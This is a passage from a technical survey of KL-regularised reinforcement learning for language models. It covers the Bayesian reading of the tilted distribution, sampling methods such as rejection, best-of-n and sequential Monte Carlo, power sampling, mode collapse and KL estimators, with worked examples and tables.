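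The same test weakens the conclusion, because a policy trained with Ziegler and colleagues' KL penalty also collapsed. Two sentences made up 7,978 of its 10,000 samples. Every text that the classifier accepted earned the same reward, so the optimal policy would have kept GPT-2's relative probabilities for those texts. Unless GPT-2 already made those two sentences far more likely than the others, the trained policy was far from optimal. This was a failure of inference by Korbak and colleagues' own distinction, because training to minimise a divergence from a good target didn't preserve variety.

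Unlike the KL-penalised method, GDC does not maximise reward, and it also replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL, which heavily penalises a policy for leaving out any kind of text that the target contains. Because GDC makes both changes at once, comparing the two methods cannot separate their effects. Minimising the forward KL can also lead to poor actions. In Levine's example, the policy can have only one peak, the actions −1 and +1 earn high rewards, and 0 earns a low one. The resulting policy is centred on 0, the worst choice. In the 17 experiments, GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most varied output, but the KL-penalised policy met the requirements slightly more often.

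GDC is not entirely separate from reinforcement learning either. Korbak shows that its update has the same form as a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, with the ratio of target to policy probability in place of the reward. Training does not maximise this ratio, because its average under the policy is the same for every policy that covers the target. But subtracting that average from each sample's ratio, a technique from reinforcement learning, made GDC's training more stable, especially with small batches.

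The first half of the argument also has exceptions, because reinforcement learning without a penalty does not always ruin a model. According to Lambert, later practice often uses a very small penalty or none. The experiments support the narrower claim that including the reference in the objective specifies how varied the output should be, which a reward for individual answers does not. They cannot show that the KL-regularised objective is "really" inference rather than reward maximisation, because the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

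### How much evidence is a reward?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, someone observes data, and the likelihood describes how the data arise. In fine-tuning, developers assume that O = 1 rather than observing it, and they choose the formula that turns rewards into likelihoods. Korbak and colleagues call the exponential "the standard approach" and mention alternatives.

The penalty strength β sets how much the assumed evidence counts. Halving β squares every likelihood, which is equivalent to observing two independent successes instead of one. Suppose a classifier gives one text a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another a 10% chance. At β = 1, the evidence favours the first text by 9 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The result is still a tilted distribution, but no longer the distribution of text given that it is inoffensive.

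Even β = 1 has no special status when the reward model is learned. The Bradley–Terry model relates people's choices only to differences between rewards, so the exponential of a single reward isn't the probability of any event that people reported. The Bayesian reading therefore explains the form of the optimal policy but doesn't show that the policy represents beliefs justified by data.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that it does not yet explain a pattern Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, in which average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Tilted distributions follow this pattern when rewards on the reference's samples are normally distributed. If the standard deviation of those rewards is σ, the tilt raises the average reward by σ²/β and gives a KL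 divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain equals σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. It remains unclear why a policy partway through training should follow the same curve.

### Control as inference

The Bayesian reading comes from an older programme called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. Levine traces it to Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements could also solve certain control problems. In 2006, Todorov described a class of decision problems that become linear, and so much easier to solve, after an exponential transformation. Kappen developed a continuous-time version, and Ziebart used related methods to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

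Levine's account combines these ideas. It gives each step its own optimality variable and conditions on all of them being 1. Its prior over actions is uniform, which leads to a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. One can represent any other prior by adding its log-probability to the reward, so the KL-regularised objective fits the same framework.

This framework also gives soft values a probabilistic meaning. Levine works backwards from the last step and computes the probability that everything from a given point onwards is optimal. For text, the soft value is β times the logarithm of this probability. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the soft value after the token "One" was 1.19. Shifting the rewards down by 3 makes it −1.81, and its exponential, 0.16, is the probability that O = 1 if the reference finishes the answer from there.

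### When the environment responds at random

When a language model writes text, the token it chooses fully determines the next state. An agent that searches the web or talks to a person also receives responses that it does not choose. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) emphasises that Levine's inference problem includes the agent's future observations as well as its actions. Conditioning on success therefore changes the probabilities of both.

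The problem appears, for example, when an agent chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a bet that pays 4 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.4 on average. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β is 1.

Naive conditioning multiplies the probability of each complete outcome by the exponential of its reward. The safe option gets 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, a winning bet gets 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73, and a losing bet gets 0.45 × e⁰ = 0.45. After rescaling, the agent bets 70% of the time. The calculation also puts the chance of winning a bet at 86%, when it is really 10%.

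The exponential gives great weight to rare, high-reward outcomes, so Levine describes the resulting behaviour as optimistic and risk-seeking. This weighting is appropriate for a language model's own tokens, because the policy can make a rare continuation more common, but not for outcomes the policy can't control, such as whether a bet wins.

Variational inference offers a repair. The approximating distribution covers both actions and responses, but Levine fixes the responses at their true probabilities, so that only the policy can change. Maximising the lower bound then gives

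π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( E[r | a] / β ),

where the average runs over the environment's responses to action a. The environment's luck is averaged before the exponential, so a rare win no longer dominates. For longer tasks, the same procedure averages over responses at every step and applies the soft value only to the agent's own choices. Levine notes that it matches Ziebart's "maximum causal entropy" method.

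| Policy | Probability of betting | Assumed chance of winning | Actual average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Naive conditioning | 70% | 86% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Variational repair | 35% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Naive conditioning does worse than making no change. With the unshifted rewards, the log-probability of the evidence is 1.51, while the best policy reaches 0.74. No policy can close this gap, because that would require better odds on the bet.

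Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the agent's own choices averages reward over the environment's real responses, so its optimum is the repaired solution. In a random environment, that optimum generally differs from the reference conditioned on success.

Recent work on agents still uses the simpler formula. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) treats a fixed language model and its environment together as the prior, and multiplies the probability of each complete run by exp(reward/β). If tools respond at random, this target favours runs in which the agent was lucky. That causes no error when a program can run many copies of a task and keep the ones that went well, as in the paper's method, but an agent with only one attempt cannot choose how its tools will respond.

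## Can the tilted distribution be sampled without training?

The tilted distribution depends only on the reference policy and the reward. A program that can draw answers from the reference and score them can therefore sample from the tilted distribution without changing the model's parameters. In the terms of Korbak and colleagues, this changes the inference step but not the target. However, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the reference.

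### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws an answer y from the reference and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. It repeats this until it accepts an answer. Accepted answers occur in proportion to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so each is an exact sample from the tilted distribution. In the Bayesian reading, the acceptance probability is the likelihood p(O = 1 | y), and the accepted answers are those with O = 1.

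In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the acceptance rate as the average of this probability over the reference's answers. The expected number of draws per accepted answer is the inverse of that rate. In the three-answer example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the program always accepts a draw of C, which has the highest reward.

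| β | Chance of accepting A | Chance of accepting B | Share of all draws accepted | Expected draws per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 67% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 13.5% | 8.4% | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 58.7 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 100 |

In rejection sampling, the expected number of draws per accepted answer equals the largest factor by which the tilt raises any answer's probability. This number is at least exp(KL(π* ‖ π₀)), because KL is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities and an average cannot exceed the maximum. If the tilted distribution is 10 nats from the reference, each accepted answer takes at least 22,000 draws on average. The bound is exact when the target is the reference conditioned on an event. For example, conditioning GPT-2's output on mentioning Paris gives a KL of 7.6 nats, so each accepted text takes about 2,000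 draws on average.

The method also needs r_max, which is unknown for a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on the resulting samples, and it did better than one trained with DPO when evaluated by human raters, language-model judges and a reward model.

### Best-of-n sampling

A deployed system usually needs a fixed limit on the number of draws. *Q-Probe* (2024) draws k answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its output approaches the tilted distribution as k grows, but a small batch may not contain the rare answers that the tilt favours. With ten draws, C is in the batch only 9.6% of the time, so no selection rule can give C the 12% share it has in the tilted distribution at β = 1.

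Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers call this "rejection sampling", although the two procedures generally produce different distributions.

To find best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference, suppose first that no two draws ever tie. Let u be the fraction of the reference's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such values has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

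KL = E[ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) ] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats.

The formula is exact when rewards vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. A language model has a discrete set of answers and can produce the same one twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is then only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as an equality. If no answer has probability above δ and no two answers have the same reward, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16, a δ of 0.00002 keeps the error below 0.01 nats. Long answers usually meet such a condition, but short ones often don't. In the earlier yes/no example, where each answer has probability one half, best-of-16 almost always returns "yes". Its divergence is 0.69 nats and can't exceed ln 2 for any n, while the formula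 grows without limit.

### How close is best-of-n to the tilted distribution?

In the three-answer example, best-of-16 returns C if any draw is C, and returns A only if all 16 draws are A, which has probability 0.70¹⁶. The table compares best-of-16 with the tilted distribution that has the same divergence from the reference.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
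| Best-of-16 | 0.003 | 0.848 | 0.149 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Tilted, β = 0.612 | 0.198 | 0.421 | 0.381 | 1.56 | 1.29 |

The tilted distribution has a higher expected reward than best-of-n at the same divergence because it takes into account how large each reward is. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so its output distribution would be the same if C's reward were 1.01 instead of 3.

In experiments, however, best-of-n often matches or beats policies trained with a KL penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, which starts from a consequence of the identity derived earlier. A policy within the same KL budget as a tilted distribution diverges from that distribution by at most its reward shortfall divided by β. In the table, this bound is 0.44 nats.

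They then consider answers of m tokens drawn independently, with a reward that sums over tokens. If the budget is δ nats per token and n = exp(mδ), the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than m. Independent tokens are a poor model of language. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to text in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and the reward is a sum of local terms.

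They also find that, for a single continuous choice, the two methods agree exactly if and only if the rewards have a maximum and the shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). Real rewards need not follow this distribution, so the agreement is approximate in general.

Both asymptotic results require n to grow exponentially with length. A 1,000-token answer needs about 22,000 samples at 0.01 nats per token and 485 million at 0.02. With a large n, an imperfect reward model is also more likely to select an answer that it overrates.

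### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling and best-of-n wait for complete answers, so they spend as much on a hopeless beginning as on a promising one. Sequential Monte Carlo scores partial answers instead. It runs many in parallel, and after each step, or after selected steps, it does the following:

1. It extends every partial answer with the reference model.
2. It weights each one by exp((V(new) − V(old))/β), where V is the soft value, the measure of attainable future reward introduced earlier.
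3. It draws a new set of partial answers in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

The weights over a whole answer multiply to exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, which is the tilt. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, suppose the program starts 100 answers, of which about 30 begin with "One" and 70 with "The". The weights are 2.99 and 0.15 respectively, so after resampling about 90 begin with "One". Of these, about three continue to C and 87 to B. The second weighting and resampling leaves about 59 copies of C, 31 of B and 10 of A, in line with the tilted distribution.

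Without the early resampling, only about one of the 100 answers would have reached C. Even with it, the 59 copies of C descend from about three originals. For long text, this duplication can leave a large population with little variety.

The procedure depends on soft values that nobody can compute exactly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses "twist functions" to estimate a partial answer's future potential. An inaccurate estimate can cause the procedure to discard a partial answer that would have ended well.

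### Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang, Suri and colleagues' Agentic Monte Carlo applies this method to agents whose parameters developers cannot change, such as proprietary models sold only through an interface. A smaller language model with 3 to 11 billion parameters learns from the agent's past runs to predict how much reward an unfinished run will still earn. At test time, Agentic Monte Carlo starts 15 runs in parallel and uses these predictions to drop weak runs and copy strong ones at selected steps.

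Hwang and colleagues trained the predictor on the total future reward of single runs, so it estimates an average rather than a soft value. They report that this worked well compared with the soft-value target, which takes more computation. They tested the method in three simulated environments: WebShop, where agents buy products; SciWorld, where they do science experiments; and TextCraft, where they craft items as in *Minecraft*.

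| Environment | Agent | Single run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
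| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Agentic Monte Carlo beat best-of-15 in eight of the nine cases, but in most of them more than half the gain over a single run came from doing 15 runs instead of one. The scores also come from the highest-reward run in each set of 15, not from a run drawn at random according to the final weights. They therefore show that the predictor improves a search, but are weak evidence of how closely the runs follow the tilted distribution.

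Training the predictor mattered, because when the researchers asked an untrained model to rate unfinished runs, the results were sometimes better than best-of-15 and sometimes worse. Agentic Monte Carlo lost in only one case, GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. The researchers suspect that the agent's runs there were too similar for the predictor to learn much from them, so it discarded some good ones.

On SciWorld, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored higher with 25 guided runs than after GRPO training. The GRPO score came from another paper, and the guided method could use the environment's reward to pick its best run.

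### Sampling from a sharpened model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from a "power distribution" without training or an external reward. This distribution is formed by raising the model's probability for each whole answer to a power α and rescaling. It is also a tilted distribution, with the answer's own log-probability as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). At their usual setting of α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

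Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model can give one answer that begins with X, with probability 0.4, and three that begin with Y, with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, samples from the power distribution begin with X 57% of the time, because 0.4² is larger than 3 × 0.2². At the corresponding temperature of 1/2, samples begin with X only 31% of the time, because the total probability of Y, 0.6, is squared before it is divided among the three answers.

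Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to sample from the power distribution. The algorithm picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after that position, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance probability depends on the probability the model assigns to each version, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each one. Karan and Du extended the drafts in blocks of 192 tokens and made ten rewriting attempts per block.

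The method was compared with GRPO training on competition mathematics. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on MATH500 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
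| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On mathematics, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, and low temperature alone recovered more than half. Power sampling's largest reported advantage over GRPO, almost 60 points on HumanEval, came from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. GRPO had reduced that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the gap shows a failed training run more than a strength of sampling.

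Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B had several attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved more problems with power sampling than with GRPO. With many attempts, power sampling solved about as many as ordinary sampling.

### Where do fine-tuned abilities come from?

The Qwen results support the view that this kind of training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The original models could already produce correct solutions, and their own probabilities were enough to favour those solutions. But the evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models trained briefly on one set of problems, so longer training on harder problems could still add new abilities. GRPO also kept a lead of about 3.5 points over power sampling on mathematics.

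More recent models show a similar pattern. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Super can solve difficult problems without worked examples in the prompt, even when few samples are correct. However, a "base" model is not always a plain model of human text. The report found repeated sampling especially informative after the "reasoning stage" of training.

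Sharpening helps only if correct answers are already fairly probable. In the three-answer example, α = 4 gives 97% of the probability to A, the answer with the lowest reward, and almost none to C. An external reward can favour a rare answer, but the program must first find it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reference's coverage of good answers limits every method that samples from it and scores the results with an imperfect reward model. For any such method, there are cases in which more computation cannot overcome this limit.

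Training can sometimes find answers that would take too many samples to find with a fixed model, because it draws each new batch from the updated policy. Suppose a task has ten steps and the reference model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then completes the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If the reward gives credit for each step, training can make the early steps reliable before it improves the later ones. Sequential Monte Carlo can use the same credit, but it has to repeat the search for every new answer. If the reward arrives only after a complete success, training has the same search problem as sampling.

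Sampling without training also repeats its extra computation for every question. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. With the same settings, this multiple grows in proportion to answer length and would reach 130 at 10,000 tokens, even if ten rewriting attempts per block were still enough. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling on a set of questions takes roughly as much computation as generating the samples for one pass of GRPO over a training set of the same size, with eight samples per question. GRPO does that computation once, during training, and the trained model then answers each question with a single sample.

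## How close does training come to the tilted distribution?

A model can lose variety during fine-tuning for two reasons. The tilted distribution π* may itself put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, so even perfect training produces a narrow model. Or π* may be varied, and training may fail to reach it. Researchers call both cases "mode collapse", meaning that the model keeps only a few of the distinct kinds of good answer, or modes. Unlike distribution collapse, which comes from maximising reward with no penalty, mode collapse can happen with a KL penalty in place. The first case needs a different objective and the second a better training method.

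### When the target is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify a narrow target distribution. They use the earlier odds formula, in which a reward gap of Δ multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δ/β). The table gives the target odds for two pairs of answers.

| β | Equally likely under the reference, rewards differ by 0.1 | Reference odds of 9 to 1, equal rewards |
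|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 9 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so at that β the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single answer.

If a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, there is no reward gap between correct answers, and the target keeps their reference odds at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. But it is a milder problem, because the target is exactly as varied as the reference's own correct answers. If a trained model is less varied than that, the target is not the cause.

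When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In a small test problem, a good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policies switched from the good answer to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, so training can follow the target closely when the problem is small.

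### What the proofs against collapse establish

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof assumes that the reference gives every action nonzero probability. The optimum multiplies each of those probabilities by a positive number, so none reaches zero. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a "deterministic or low-support distribution".

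The proof shows only that every probability is above zero. In the table's last row, the lower-scoring answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which satisfies the theorem, but no one would ever see the model give that answer. The proof also covers only the optimal policy, so its result may not hold for a policy that training has not brought to the optimum.

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It chooses a reward threshold for good answers and an anchor z, the good answer in the batch that the reference finds most likely. Every good answer y then gets a new reward:

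r(z) + β · ln( π₀(z) / π₀(y) ).

The extra term cancels the difference in reference probability between the correct answers. Suppose the reference gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.45, a rare correct answer 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.50, and β is 0.1. The common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare answer's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.22, so the target gives each correct answer a probability of almost 0.5.

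MARA makes individual answers above the threshold equally likely, so a solution with a thousand acceptable wordings still gets a hundred times the total probability of one with ten. Among these answers, the target also no longer favours fluent text over garbled text, so the reward has to score garbled answers below the threshold.

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, with equal rewards for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, which covered several values of β, ended up producing only one number. Many of the runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often. The ordinary target has the same odds of 1 versus 2 as the starting model, so unless those odds were already extreme, the runs that produced only one number had missed their target. Most of them settled on 1, which was more likely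 under the starting model. Those that settled on 2 had ended up with the number the target made less likely. MARA may therefore have helped by counteracting a fault in training as well as by improving the target.

The results on harder tasks are more modest. On creative questions, the version of MARA with a forward KL penalty averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure based on the meaning of the answers showed no gain over GRPO. In drug design, MARA found more unique high-reward molecules than the existing method in all four comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

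### Reverse and forward fits

A common explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising the usual objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*. If the policy cannot represent π*, minimising the reverse KL tends to concentrate it on one peak of π*, while minimising the forward KL tends to spread it over all of them.

For example, suppose we fit a single bell curve to a target with two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best reverse-KL fit sits almost exactly on one peak and misses the other, with a divergence of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The best forward-KL fit is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2. It covers both peaks but puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%.

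GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the fitted curve having a restricted shape. A model flexible enough to match the target reaches it by minimising either divergence. Large language models are very flexible, so the direction of the divergence alone does not explain why they collapse. However, a short training run can behave like a restricted fit.

Replacing the penalty with a forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is a different change. It doesn't turn training into a forward-KL fit to π*. It creates a new optimum:

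π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. In the example with two correct answers and one wrong one, at β = 0.1, the forward penalty's optimum still gives the wrong answer 4.8% of the time, against 0.005% for the usual penalty, and both keep the correct answers at 9 to 1. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that choosing a suitable divergence can reduce the loss of diversity. If it does so when correct answers earn equal rewards, the benefit of a forward penalty must come from the course of training, because its optimum has the same odds.

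### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training can also miss the target because the program computes the wrong gradient, the direction in which it adjusts the model. Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the gradient depends on how they do it. Write ρ for the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Three estimators are common:

- k1 = −ln ρ
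- k2 = (ln ρ)² / 2
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

k1 is the log-ratio used earlier, whose average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL. The average of k3 is the same, but its values are never negative and usually vary less. The average of k2 is only approximately right.

Training code can use a KL estimate in two ways. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, so that training makes samples with high estimates less likely. Or it can put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it, treating the sampled tokens as given. The exact gradient of the average estimate has two parts, one from the change in which samples appear and one from the change in each sample's value. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the first part, and differentiating it in the loss captures only the second.

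In the earlier yes/no example, the reference outputs "yes" half the time and the policy outputs it 90% of the time. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of "yes" is 0.198. A positive gradient makes training lower the probability of "yes", back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average | Gradient, in reward | Gradient, in loss |
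|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of the forward KL. The reverse and forward KL gradients are nearly equal close to the reference (0.097 and 0.100 when the policy outputs "yes" 60% of the time) but differ by a factor of two at 90%. With k3 in the reward, the gradient is the reverse KL's minus the forward KL's. In this example that difference has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

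*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) credits two groups, one of them Tang and Munos, with identifying such errors earlier that year. The common implementation of GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so it does not optimise the objective its users intend. Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average for the divergence of a whole answer, and training with it was stable. Training became unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss, and collapsed with k3 in the reward. Training with k3 in the loss was stable despite its incorrect gradient, but k1 in the reward led to better performance, both on mathematics and on other subjects.

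*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) recommends combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which is correct when the samples come from the current policy. For a single token, this matches the table. Over a whole answer, a loss that treats each token separately omits the effect of early tokens on later divergence. In the earlier two-token example, the second token adds to the divergence only if the first is A, but a token-by-token loss leaves this out when adjusting the first token.

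Many training systems also generate samples with a slightly older copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues note that in this case none of the configurations they tested gives the correct gradient, although the KL penalty can still stabilise training.

### Measuring the loss of diversity

To measure mode collapse, researchers must decide when two correct answers count as different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids subjective judgments by using ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program both checks an answer and identifies its mode. The tasks are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, short Python functions, algebra and choosing ingredients for a snack. In graph colouring, each valid colouring is a mode.

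Their diversity measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes. If a fraction q of the correct answers belongs to each mode, the measure is

D = 1 − Σ q².

An even split between two modes gives 0.5, a 9-to-1 split gives 0.18, and a single mode gives 0. The measure does not depend on how often the model is correct. This matters because a more accurate model can produce more distinct solutions in a fixed number of attempts without spreading its correct answers more evenly.

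d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three reinforcement-learning methods on five tasks, using five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model at first solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

They also trained a half-billion-parameter model with KL penalties of several strengths. Larger values of β preserved more diversity but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct. This trade-off is strong evidence that training did not reach π*. Every correct answer earned the same reward, so the correct answers are as diverse under π* as under the reference at every positive β. If training had reached π*, lowering β would have raised accuracy without reducing that diversity. Part of the effect could come from testing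 on new problems, or from measuring diversity only on problems with at least two correct answers, a set that changes with accuracy.

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested replay as an alternative to a stronger penalty. They saved one correct example of each mode the model found and trained on the saved examples equally. With the smallest model, adding replay to a variant of GRPO raised the eight-attempt success rate by 34 percentage points and diversity by 0.29, averaged over the tasks. At matched diversity, replay was more accurate than the KL penalty on average, but the penalty did better on the Python and snack tasks, where the starting model's outputs were already varied. Replay can only preserve modes the model has found at least once.

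Seven leading models answered 99% of problems correctly on the same tasks, but their average diversity was only 0.23. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters reached 0.57, although it answered only 27% of its problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a set of harder graph-colouring problems on every attempt, but averaged only 1.16 different colourings over eight attempts at a problem. These are finished models, so the figures do not show which stage of training narrowed their output. The tasks also require short answers in fixed formats, and several solutions are not always more useful than one.

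### How common answers crowd out rare ones

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. A common correct answer appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still.

The example with two correct answers and one wrong one shows how strong the loop can be. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward with no penalty. Each score then changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start, the common correct answer's score rises nine times as fast as the rare one's.

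| Share of answers correct | Odds of common to rare | Diversity D | KL from reference (nats) | Smallest possible KL at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reference) | 9 to 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 25 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 80 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

As accuracy approaches 100%, the odds grow without limit. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which can make a rare answer disappear sooner in real training.

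Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to maximising expected reward and propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. In this example, though, the gradient steps cause the collapse. The objective only permits it, because every way of splitting probability between the two correct answers earns the same expected reward.

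A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 9 to 1 only weakly. A policy that always gives the common correct answer is 0.105 nats further from the reference than one that splits its correct answers 9 to 1. At β = 0.01, that difference adds 0.001 units of reward to the penalty. This explains why a policy can lose variety during training even when the optimum under the penalty is varied.

### Staying close without a penalty

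The table also shows that the policy stays near the smallest possible KL divergence for its accuracy, although nothing in the objective requires this. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own samples generally has this effect. Such training can reinforce only answers that the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards any set of examples.

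Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. In each case they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same prompts. They ran GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks to measure forgetting. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

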